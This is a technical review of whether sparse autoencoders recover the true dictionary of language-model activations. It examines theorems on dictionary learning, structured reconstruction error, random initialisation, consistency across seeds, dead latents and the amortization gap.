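In an example with 768 dimensions, each sample has 10 active atoms. The atoms are random except that each has a cosine of 0.1 with one shared direction, so the average cosine between two atoms is 0.01. If the strengths are +1 or −1 at random, the shared direction typically contributes about 0.1 to the inner product of two samples, and the random overlaps contribute about 0.36. Around 18% of pairs with no atom in common then pass the test by mistake. If all strengths are +1, the shared direction contributes 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, as much as a shared atom would, and around 92% of such pairs pass.

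The version of the algorithm that uses the direction of greatest variance is meant to tolerate a nonzero mean, but the calculation behind it drops products of different atoms because it assumes the signs are independent. With 40 active atoms of strength +1 in the same example, the average squared reading is 16 along the shared direction and about 2 along the atom, so this version would return the shared direction instead of the atom.

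The loss of cancellation also weakens the guarantees proved for autoencoders. In *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) analysed a simple autoencoder that starts close to the true dictionary. They prove that its encoder finds the right support for k up to about n/log n when coefficients have mean zero. For non-negative coefficients, they have to assume worst-case interference, and the limit falls to about log² n. Ignoring constants, these limits are 298 and 60 for n = 2,304.

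The non-negative case also requires a coherence of at most about 1/(k log n). At k = 60, that is 0.002, a tenth of the lowest coherence possible for 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues call their limit on k rather restrictive and suggest that it may come from their analysis. Not every method needs coefficients with a zero mean, since the theorems of Li and Liang and of Peng and colleagues both assume coefficients between 0 and 1.

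### Centring and differencing

The simplest fix is to subtract the average activation from every sample. Zhu and colleagues note that classical dictionary learning often does this in advance. Adding a bias to the model serves a similar purpose and is equivalent to adding an atom that is always active with a coefficient of 1.

In the example with 10 atoms of strength +1, the shared direction adds the same amount to every activation, so centring removes it completely. If atoms are active independently and their number varies around 10, the shared direction still contributes about 0.1 to a typical inner product after centring. This is the same as with random signs, so centring restores the cancellation for independent atoms.

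It doesn't do so for atoms that tend to occur together. Once the 2014 algorithm has found the samples that contain atom i, it averages them to obtain the atom's direction. After centring, every other atom j contributes

κ · (Pr[j active | i active] − Pr[j active])

times its own direction to this average. Suppose atom j is active in 1% of all samples but in 50% of those that contain atom i. The average then includes 0.49κ of atom j. With random signs, atom j would contribute nothing, no matter how often the two occurred together. Positive strengths thus turn co-occurrence into an error in the recovered direction, and more data doesn't reduce it.

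The bias of an SAE may not centre the data. Dorrell shows that for a very wide dictionary with an L1 penalty and almost perfect reconstruction, the best bias is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. If a single feature has strength 1 in 10% of samples and 0 in the rest, the mean is 0.1 but the median is 0, so subtracting the median leaves the feature's coefficient unchanged.

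Subtracting one sample from another, as Barak and colleagues propose, doesn't remove the effect of co-occurrence either. Atoms from the same sample share a sign in the difference, so a group of tennis features would be all positive or all negative, and their contributions wouldn't cancel.

Differencing also creates weak coefficients for common atoms, but hardly ever for rare ones. If an atom is active independently in half of all samples, a third of the differences that involve it subtract one active strength from another, and the result can be close to zero.

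### Strengths that vary together

Some measured strengths depend on each other. In Gemma-2-2b, the latent for "some of" weakens as the latent for "all of" strengthens on intermediate expressions, and vice versa. Absorption can also weaken a parent feature's latent when its child feature is active. The SAE may have caused part of this dependence.

Even weak correlations can matter when many atoms are active. If the strengths of k active atoms have a pairwise correlation of r, the standard deviation of their sum is √(1 + (k − 1)r) times what it would be if they were independent. For k = 200 and r = 0.05, this factor is 3.3. Centring doesn't remove these fluctuations, so any direction the atoms share would still connect unrelated samples. If the correlation arises because some activations are longer than others, rescaling them all to the same length would remove much of it.

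Statistics of the raw activations avoid the SAE's distortions, but we can infer little about the coefficients from them. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plots individual activation coordinates in Llama-3-8B. Before the attention and MLP blocks, the model's two main kinds of component, the coordinates look roughly Gaussian. Inside the blocks, they have a sharper peak and longer tails. The Gaussian shape is compatible with sparse atoms, because a coordinate that adds up small contributions from 200 atoms would also look Gaussian.

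A test of the activations' lengths is slightly more informative. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used linear regression to predict an activation's squared length from the activation itself, and the prediction was almost perfect. If atoms are perpendicular and each always has the same strength when active, the squared length is exactly a linear function of the activation. The fit gets worse if strengths vary. For rare, independent atoms, the regression would explain 94% of the variance if strengths were uniform between 0 and 1, and 75% if they followed an exponential distribution.

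The near-perfect fit therefore seems to be evidence against very heavy-tailed strengths, but a large average activation would also produce it. If b is the average activation and u is an activation's deviation from it, the activation's squared length is ‖b‖² + 2⟨b, u⟩ + ‖u‖². The middle term is linear in the activation and accounts for most of the variation in squared length when b is large. Repeating the test on centred activations would remove this effect.

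### How much SAEs leave unexplained

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 latents on COCO, a dataset of captioned images. For Gemma 3 1B, the residual fell from 0.277 with 32 active latents to 0.201 with 128. For the 4B model, it fell from 0.280 to 0.215. Using four times as many active latents reduced the residuals by only about a quarter, yet the paper presents them as small enough to justify assuming sparsity.

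Larger dictionaries may not remove the rest of the error either. As Engels and colleagues explain, Gao and colleagues found that an SAE's error falls with the number of latents as a power law plus a constant, and the constant suggests that some error would remain at any size.

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions to predict the error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested them on another 97,000. In most layers, the regressions explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. They also explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, with lower values for SAEs that had more latents or a higher L0. The predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so it isn't just a correction for reconstructions that are too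 short.

The error vector could be predictable from the activation even if it were independent noise, because the activation contains the noise. In a direction where noise makes up half of the variance, the activation predicts half of the noise's variance. The predictability of the error's length is harder to explain this way. The squared length of Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 2,304 dimensions varies by only about 3%, and no linear function of the activation would predict that variation. So the error must contain something that depends on the text.

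Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that the regression predicts and the part that remains.

| | Linearly predictable part | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|
| As the number of latents grows, at a fixed L0 | Shrinks | Roughly constant in middle layers, falls somewhat in others |
| Variance left unexplained by a new SAE trained on this part | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | About 5 percentage points higher | Lower |
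| Effect on the language model's predictions | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

They suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of atoms the SAE hasn't learned, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, which could be Gaussian noise or features that aren't single directions. They attribute most of the remaining part to the SAE's own mistakes. A poor encoder is probably not the main cause, because replacing it with a sample-by-sample solver reduced the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the remaining part almost unchanged.

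To check their estimates, they used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations and added known amounts of noise. Noise added to these activations correlated at 0.98 with the estimate of the dense component, and noise added to the SAE's output correlated at 0.90 with the estimate of the SAE's errors.

However, the method did not work on sums of random directions, even without noise, when tested with 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at a time. This is a serious limitation, because a linear map can't cleanly separate missing atoms from learned ones when there are more atoms than dimensions. Some of the "remaining part" could therefore be atoms that a larger SAE would learn, although its steady size in middle layers is evidence against this.

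### When structured error prevents recovery

The noise in the theorems is whatever remains after subtracting all the atoms, whereas SAE error can also include atoms the SAE hasn't learned. Those missing atoms belong to the dictionary, so they don't violate the assumption of independent noise, but they do violate the assumption that the algorithm learns as many directions as there are atoms. They also disturb the learned directions far more than Gaussian noise of the same size.

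The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left about 15% of the activations' squared length unexplained. For an activation made of 40 nearly perpendicular atoms of strength 1, an error of that size has about the same squared length as six atoms. If the error were Gaussian noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions, it would typically change the activation's component along any given direction by only 0.09. If the error were instead six missing atoms, it would change the component along each of their directions by about 1.

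Features missing from a dictionary can also affect the atoms it contains. Dorrell derives conditions for when an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty can leave a feature out. A missing feature can stay entirely in the error if it varies widely while each latent is inactive. But if "labrador" is missing and occurs only when the "dog" latent is active, the optimal "dog" latent has to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two features are perpendicular. The error of such an SAE is therefore related to its dictionary, whereas Arora and colleagues require noise that is unrelated to the dictionary.

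The dense component is a more direct challenge to the noise assumption, because it would remain even if the SAE had learned every atom. The harm it does depends on its average when a given atom is active. If that average is zero, it can still cancel out over enough samples, even if it is larger on some texts than on others. If it averages 0.2 in a perpendicular direction whenever an atom of strength 1 is active, averaging those samples gives a direction with a cosine of 0.98 to the atom. If it averages 1, the cosine is 0.71, and more data doesn't raise it.

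One possible solution is to model the dense component explicitly. Engels and colleagues point to existing dictionary-learning methods for data with both a sparse and a dense part, and suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs alongside the sparse latents. Such a channel could absorb the dense component only if that component is confined to a few dimensions.

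## Can training from a random start reach the true dictionary?

Even with ideal data, the theorems about alternating methods assume that the algorithm starts near the true dictionary. SAE training starts from random weights. It also computes coefficients in a single pass and uses an optimiser that the theorems don't cover.

### How far away a random start is

The 2015 theorem of Arora and colleagues requires each starting column to be within c/log n of its atom, where c is a small constant. If c = 1 and n = 768, this distance is 0.15. Two unit vectors at distance d have a cosine of 1 − d²/2, so each starting column needs a cosine of about 0.99 with its atom.

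With 4,096 atoms, the one closest to a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.14 with it (the usual approximation, √(2 ln m/n), gives 0.15). That is a distance of 1.3, hardly closer than the 1.41 between perpendicular directions. Starting from data samples doesn't help much. A sample made of 40 nearly perpendicular atoms of equal strength has a cosine of about 0.16 with each of them, so it isn't clearly closer to any one of the 40.

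Arora and colleagues find their starting dictionary with a separate procedure. It takes two samples that share an atom and weights every other sample by the product of its inner products with those two. Samples that contain the shared atom get the largest weights, so the direction of greatest variance in the weighted data is close to that atom. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the stated running time for k = 40 and the sizes above is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a modern GPU could do in seconds. But the procedure relies on the same assumptions about k, frequencies and co-occurrence as the rest of the theorem.

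Ruetz and Schnass prove convergence from starting dictionaries much further from the true one, under a different condition. Each starting column's cosine with its own atom must be at least about log m times as large as any column's cosine with an atom other than its own. The starting dictionary must also be fairly incoherent, a requirement that random directions roughly meet.

Random starts still fail the condition, which requires a column's best match to beat its second-best by a factor of 8.3 for m = 4,096, ignoring constants. For a random column, the margin is typically about 7%. If each of 4,096 random columns were matched to its closest atom, about 37% of the atoms would have no column. Columns must also start closer to their atoms as k grows. If all atoms are equally common and evenly spread, a column's cosine with the right atom must be at least about √(k ln m/n), which is 0.66 for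 k = 40. A random start gives a cosine of 0.14, which would be enough only for k = 1.

Ruetz and Schnass agree that a random start is unlikely to meet their condition, and note that some well-behaved starts lead both of their algorithms to a wrong dictionary. They still expect a large share of a random dictionary's columns to meet the condition and converge, but at these sizes hardly any would meet it.

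Training doesn't always need to start close to the true dictionary, though. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs from random weights on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active per sample. The latents of TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true atoms. Those of SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.63, close to the roughly 0.6 that random directions would score in 8 dimensions after matching each to an atom.

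### Adam and the analysed updates

In each round, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues subtracts a small multiple of a vector g from each column. They prove that this brings the column closer to its atom, because g has a large enough positive inner product with the column's error (the column minus the atom).

SAE researchers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients. This can reverse the sign of the inner product between the update and a column's error. Suppose the error, meaning the column minus the atom, is (1, −2) and the gradient is (3, 1). Their inner product is 1, so a small step of ordinary gradient descent brings the column closer to the atom. Adam's first step instead subtracts the same amount from both weights, a multiple of (1, 1), and moves the column away from the atom because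 the inner product of (1, 1) with the error is −1.

The proof doesn't apply to Adam, but Adam may work better in practice, particularly for rare atoms. If a latent fires on a fraction p of samples and training processes one sample at a time, its average gradient is proportional to p and its root-mean-square gradient to √p. Adam roughly divides the average by the root-mean-square, so its updates scale roughly with √p. Lowering p from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ then slows learning by a factor of about 30, compared with 1,000 for ordinary gradient descent.

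### Do different seeds give the same dictionary?

If the random start didn't matter, SAEs trained from different seeds would end up with the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

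Song and colleagues report much better agreement, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder directions, compared with about 0.14 for random directions at that size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

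| | Activations | Latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, output of an MLP block | 32,768 | Share of latents with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP block | 131,072 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, between layers | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, between layers | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |

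Part of the gap comes from the difference in measures. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that three quarters of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0.2. But in one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their SAEs do seem to agree more than those of Paulo and Belrose.

The number of latents probably explains some of this, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and at higher L0. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The amount of training has the opposite effect, since longer training increased overlap and Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributes.

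The two papers also disagree about which design is more consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs rarely fired, and these added little to the average. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates and may stay close to its random start, so an SAE with many such latents will look inconsistent even if its other latents are consistent.

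Rare latents agree less in TopK SAEs too. In Song and colleagues' data, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens, while those that nearly always reappeared fired on 0.44%. Removing a set of the reproducible latents damaged reconstruction much more than removing four times as many of the others. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compares firing patterns instead of directions and similarly finds that the weakest latents, which together have 10% of the total squared activation, account for 28 to 40% of the disagreement between seeds.

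If a language model has far more atoms than the SAE has latents, two SAEs could disagree because each has found different true atoms. Song and colleagues tested this case by training SAEs with 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 atoms in 20 dimensions, and found poor recovery. The latents had an average cosine of 0.74 with their closest atoms, compared with about 0.67 for random directions, and 0.62 with each other, compared with about 0.52 for random directions.

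When SAEs have more latents than there are atoms, their agreement with each other can look worse than their recovery of the atoms. SAEs with 160 latents for 80 atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the atoms but only 0.77 with each other. The first average includes only the best 80 latents, while the second also includes the 80 without an atom of their own.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of directions within the same subspace. The subspace that these latents span in one run also fits the unstable latents from other runs well. In a synthetic model whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs found the subspace but not the individual features. On GPT-2, though, the unstable latents effectively span around 60% of the 768 dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

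They also used the reproducible latents to build a better start. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had few unstable latents. But training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help lower the loss.

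### Dead latents

Training never updates some latents because they output zero on every sample. When a latent outputs zero on a sample, its decoder column adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change to its encoder weights leaves the output at zero. The gradient for both sets of weights on that sample is therefore zero.

Precautions reduce the number of dead latents, as Gao and colleagues found, but don't always prevent them. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE for GPT-2 and gave dead latents new random directions every 15,000 steps, but 11% of the latents still ended up dead.

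The share of dead latents varies widely in recent work. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and the share ranged from less than 5% to more than 95%. For every language model they tried, they could train an SAE with no dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to text embeddings for medical search. In an SAE for Gemini embeddings, 29% of the latents were dead at an L0 of 64, compared with 4% at an L0 of 256.

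Simon and colleagues trace many of these deaths to the average activation. If w holds a latent's encoder weights and ȳ is the average activation, the latent's reading is

⟨w, y⟩ = ⟨w, ȳ⟩ + ⟨w, y − ȳ⟩.

The first term is the same for every sample. If it is negative enough, the second term never brings the reading above zero, and the latent is dead before training begins. Let ρ be the length of ȳ divided by the typical distance of an activation from ȳ. Among 100,000 samples, the second term reaches at most about 4.26 standard deviations, so the share of random latents that start out dead is

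Φ(−4.26/ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is practically zero for ρ = 1, 20% for ρ = 5, and close to 50% for very large ρ. In a TopK SAE, latents with positive readings can also be dead, because those aligned with the average activation always beat them. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, a similar formula gives 94% dead latents for ρ = 5. In GPT-2, ρ is below 1. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, it is about 15.

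Subtracting the average activation before training removes this cause. In AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to less than 5%. Other remedies give dead latents a training signal. Resampling moves them to new directions, often ones where the reconstruction error is large. An auxiliary loss trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. The auxiliary loss helps latents that TopK excludes because others have larger readings, but does little for those whose readings are always negative. These can recover only once the SAE's bias has learned the average activation, which is very slow when ρ is large.

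An SAE can have dead latents even when there are atoms left to learn. In *Explanations that Transfer*, adding an auxiliary loss reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% on the same embeddings. The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* has four times as many atoms as the SAEs have latents, yet dead latents became more common at low L0, even with an auxiliary loss. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

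Even if no latents are dead, there may be fewer atoms than latents, because surplus latents can stay active by splitting or duplicating features.

### The amortization gap

Even an SAE with the true dictionary in its decoder can't compute the right coefficients for every sample in one pass. O'Neill and colleagues prove this for any encoder that applies a ReLU to a linear map of its input, when there are more atoms than dimensions and any two atoms can occur together.

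Let R_ij be the reading of latent i for a sample that contains only atom j, at strength 1. If atom i is active alone, latent i gives the right coefficient only if R_ii = 1. If atoms i and j are active with strengths x_i and x_j, latent i reads

R_ii x_i + R_ij x_j,

which equals x_i only if R_ij = 0. Applying this to every pair makes R the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But R is the product of the encoder matrix and the dictionary, so its rank is at most n, which is smaller than m. In the toy case with five atoms in four dimensions, the encoder read 2.5 for a "championship match" feature with strength 2. Different weights could correct that sample, but only by introducing an error in another.

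A bias doesn't help if strengths vary, because a latent that is correct at two different strengths must have a bias of zero. TopK and JumpReLU don't help either, since they leave the readings of active latents unchanged.

The result does not rule out recovering the dictionary with a one-pass encoder. The 2015 theorem's algorithm does so, and it needs only the right support and signs on nearly all samples, while the result concerns exact coefficients for all possible samples. The result's proof also relies on every pair of atoms occurring together. Many pairs never occur together in real text, so an encoder has fewer cases to get right.

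O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and 3 active per sample. They first trained encoders directly on the true coefficients, without using the dictionary. Adding a hidden layer to a standard SAE encoder raised its correlation with the true coefficients by about 0.1. The improvement was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the stronger encoder and a method that solves for each sample's coefficients separately both found dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one. Errors in the coefficients can therefore lead to errors in the dictionary.

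The gap looks smaller in language models. On GPT-2, the encoder with the extra layer lowered the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055, with slightly fewer active latents but twice as many dead ones. The solver that Engels and colleagues tried also reduced the error only slightly. But these results only cover reconstruction error, which can be low even when the latents are wrong.

The gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and learns to find the best coefficients, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out. Imperfect training may be why the multistep encoder of Nelson and colleagues made SAEs more consistent on synthetic data but not on Pythia-160M.

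## Do theorems written for sparse autoencoders assume less?

Since 2025, several papers have proved theorems about SAEs instead of the classical algorithms. These theorems drop some of the older assumptions, such as mean-zero coefficients, but most allow far fewer active atoms per sample. The results by Peng, Nelson and Dorrell in earlier sections mostly describe SAEs that are already close to optimal. The theorems below concern how training reaches that point, or whether the optimum is the true dictionary.

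### A convergence proof from random weights

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified SAE can recover every atom from a random start. They assume that:

- each sample has at most k active atoms, where k stays constant as m grows;
- coefficients are non-negative, and each atom is strongly active in a fair share of its samples;
- for any two atoms i and j, Pr[j active | i active] is much smaller than 1/√m;
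- every atom is about as common as the most common one, up to a power of log m;
- the atoms point in random directions.

Strengths don't have to be independent or have mean zero. Classical proofs use random signs to cancel interference, whereas this proof uses the randomness of the dictionary.

The limit on co-occurrence is also looser than in the 2015 theorem of Arora and colleagues. For m = 32,768 and k = 3, ignoring constants, the probability that one atom is active given that another is can be as high as 0.55%, about 60 times what it would be if the atoms were independent. A feature that implies another still violates this limit, because the conditional probability is 1. An atom that is independent of the others also violates it if it is active in more than 0.55% of samples, which excludes anything as common as the dense latents. If 200 atoms were active at once, even perfectly uniform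 co-occurrence would exceed the limit, since each pair's conditional probability would be 0.6%.

The limit seems to affect the algorithm as well as the proof. In a 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on data built from 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, with three atoms active per sample. The share of atoms recovered fell sharply as the highest conditional probability approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

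The 2025 version also defines identifiability to allow for feature splitting. Another dictionary counts as equivalent if its atoms can be sorted into separate groups, one for each true atom, so that a positive combination of the atoms in each group points in nearly the same direction as the group's true atom. For example, "men's tennis" and "women's tennis" could replace "tennis". Chen and colleagues prove that data meeting their conditions on sparsity, strength, co-occurrence and coherence determine the smallest such dictionary. But they compare this dictionary only with others that meet the same conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out explanations in which some features always occur together.

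### Matching firing frequencies

The training method grew out of an experiment in which Chen and colleagues controlled how often latents fired by adjusting their biases. Latents learned features reliably when their firing frequency p was close to the feature's frequency f, or somewhat above it. The paper calls this *neuron resonance*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and for a fairly large constant k, the theory predicts that recovery works for

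f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, nf).

In the simplified algorithm, each update moves a latent towards a weighted sum of the samples on which it fires. A latent that starts slightly closer to one atom responds more strongly to samples containing that atom, so the sum contains more of it and the latent moves closer to it. If the latent fires too often, samples without the atom obscure its contribution to the sum.

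Chen and colleagues expect a narrow range of workable frequencies in language models, because the number of atoms, m, is much larger than the activation dimension, n. But by their formula, the range is narrow only when m exceeds n², which is 5.3 million for Gemma-2-2b. With fewer atoms, a feature that occurs on 0.01% of tokens could be learned by latents that fire on anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of tokens.

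### What the proof replaces the good start with

Instead of a starting dictionary close to the true one, Chen and colleagues use so many random latents that, for every atom, at least one is already much closer to it than to any other atom. The theorem requires about m·p^(−k) latents. It also limits p to at most m^(−(1+1/k)/2), so for k of 3 or more the number of latents must be at least

m^((k+3)/2),

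ignoring constants. For 32,768 atoms, this is about 3.5 × 10¹³ latents when k = 3 and 2 × 10²⁹ when k = 10.

The proof makes each latent's output infinitesimally small so that latents don't affect each other. In simulations without this simplification, an SAE recovered all the atoms with far fewer latents than the proof requires. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, and the other latents stop learning it. The number of latents needed still grew roughly exponentially with k in the paper's synthetic experiments.

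The proof covers gradient descent on the whole dataset with a smooth activation function and weights rescaled to length 1 after each step. It holds every latent's bias fixed, although the method is called *bias adaptation*. Chen and colleagues argue that this loses nothing, because the readings stay approximately Gaussian during the few steps the proof needs, so a fixed bias already determines how often the latent fires. That argument relies on the atoms being random. They cite experiments with atoms drawn uniformly from a sphere as evidence that the theory doesn't depend on Gaussian atoms, but this is hardly a different case, because dividing a Gaussian vector by its length gives exactly such an atom.

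### The version used on language models

For language models, Chen and colleagues use a different algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA). It divides the latents into groups with different target firing frequencies, for example from 50% down to 0.01%. Adam trains the weights, while a separate rule lowers the bias of latents that fire too often and raises the bias of those that almost never fire.

GBA recovered every atom on synthetic data where half the samples had three active atoms and half had 20. A TopK SAE recovered 98% with an L0 of 20 but only 23% with an L0 of 50. GBA recovered 4% when its target frequencies were badly chosen, so their range still has to cover the true frequencies. Chen and colleagues say that the proof extends to several groups, but each group would have to meet the same conditions, including that all atoms be similarly common. Under a power law with an exponent of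 1, the most common of m atoms is m times as common as the rarest, which violates that condition.

On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, GBA reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity. The paper also reports that GBA was significantly more consistent across seeds, but only 0.37% of its latents (about 240 of 66,000) had a counterpart in another run with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 0.32% (about 210) for TopK. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than both in most of the paper's comparisons.

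If every GBA run had closely recovered every atom, each atom would have produced a matching pair of latents. The layer could then have had at most about 240 atoms, which is hard to believe. So GBA almost certainly didn't achieve on Qwen what the theorem guarantees on ideal data.

The results on Gemma-2-2b are more encouraging. GBA explained more variance than six other designs (90%, against 87% for the next best) and had by far the lowest absorption score (0.004, against 0.016). The theorem can't explain the low absorption score, because its limit on co-occurrence excludes the parent and child features that cause absorption.

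### Right directions, wrong coefficients

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In the paper's model, the features' coefficients are non-negative, independent and identically distributed. The SAE has no bias, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and minimises only squared error.

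The paper's first theorem gives an optimal SAE in closed form when overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Its latents equal the true atoms, so the dictionary is right, but it can still get the coefficients wrong. In one example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which gives the activation (0.5, 0.2). The latents output 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first latent has the largest output even though the second atom has the largest coefficient.

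No other method could recover those coefficients from this sample either, because coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation and are sparser. The example therefore shows a limit of the data and is little evidence about SAEs in particular.

The theorem also needs an unstated restriction. If three atoms are spaced at 120 degrees in a plane, a ReLU SAE with four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstructs every activation perfectly. Using the true atoms as latents makes the reconstruction half as long as it should be when two atoms are active at equal strength, so the optimal SAE doesn't contain the true dictionary. The same construction works in n dimensions with 2n latents, so squared error alone can't identify atoms in a wide SAE.

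Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is optimal as the probability that an atom is active goes to zero, and that it is the only optimum if there are exactly as many latents as atoms. In that limit, almost every nonzero activation contains a single atom and already points in its direction. Language models are far from this limit. Even if only 200 of 32,768 atoms are active, so that 99.4% are inactive, a sample with only one active atom would be extremely rare.

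These two theorems also require every pair of atoms to have a cosine of zero or less. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy this, so the limit for Pythia-160M is 1,536. The paper's synthetic data has 200 atoms in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40.

The proposed remedy gives some neurons more weight than others in the reconstruction error. Let e be the vector of errors in the coefficients, and Γ the diagonal matrix of weights. When the SAE's latents equal the true atoms, its weighted loss differs from the squared coefficient error by

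eᵀ(AᵀΓ²A − I)e.

Cui and colleagues choose smaller weights for neurons that mix more features, which reduces the overlaps in AᵀΓ²A. But this matrix has rank at most n, so it can't equal the m × m identity matrix. The formula also compares losses for a fixed SAE and doesn't show that training on the weighted loss produces a better SAE. In the example above, no choice of weights could recover the coefficients 1.0 and 0.8.

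In practice, the weights are based on variance. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average interpretability score from about 76% to 80%, with gains in all 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict when the latent will fire, so it doesn't test whether the latents match atoms.

### An approximation that needs one active atom

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) covers a wider class of methods, including transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. The theory allows coefficients to have any non-negative distribution and the encoder and decoder to have separate weights.

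Tang and colleagues make the loss tractable by keeping only the samples with exactly one active atom. If each of the m atoms is active with probability at most q, they bound the error of this approximation by m²q²C, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any sample. They require q ≤ 1/m. If every atom is active with probability 1/m, samples have one active atom on average, and the bound is C, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 1% of C would require an average of at most 0.1 active atoms per sample.

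The bound also needs the atoms to be roughly independent, which the paper doesn't list as an assumption. If two atoms always occur together, neither is ever active alone, so the approximate loss leaves out both. The true loss can then be proportional to q, which is much larger than q² when q is small.

Under the approximation, the loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each atom correctly on its own. Many SAEs, including the one with 2n latents along the positive and negative axes, can do this without learning any of the atoms. A strict limit on active latents would prevent this. If only one latent can be active per sample, the SAE can reconstruct an atom perfectly only if one of its decoder directions matches that atom.

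Tang and colleagues use the same approximation to explain dead latents. Suppose an SAE has at least as many latents as there are atoms, and each atom activates exactly one latent. If one latent responds to two atoms, at least one other latent responds to none. The paper proves that such arrangements can be *partial minima*, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss.

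SAE training updates the encoder and decoder together, so it won't necessarily get stuck at a partial minimum. In the paper's example, one latent points halfway between two perpendicular atoms and the other latent is dead. The loss stays constant as the first latent rotates all the way to either atom. Once it reaches that atom, it no longer responds to the other one, which the dead latent could then learn.

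Restarting dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, as the explanation predicts. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) provides more direct evidence from synthetic data with 16,384 known atoms in 768 dimensions. Training recipes that included restarts recovered substantially more of these atoms, but they also changed the learning rate and the sparsity.

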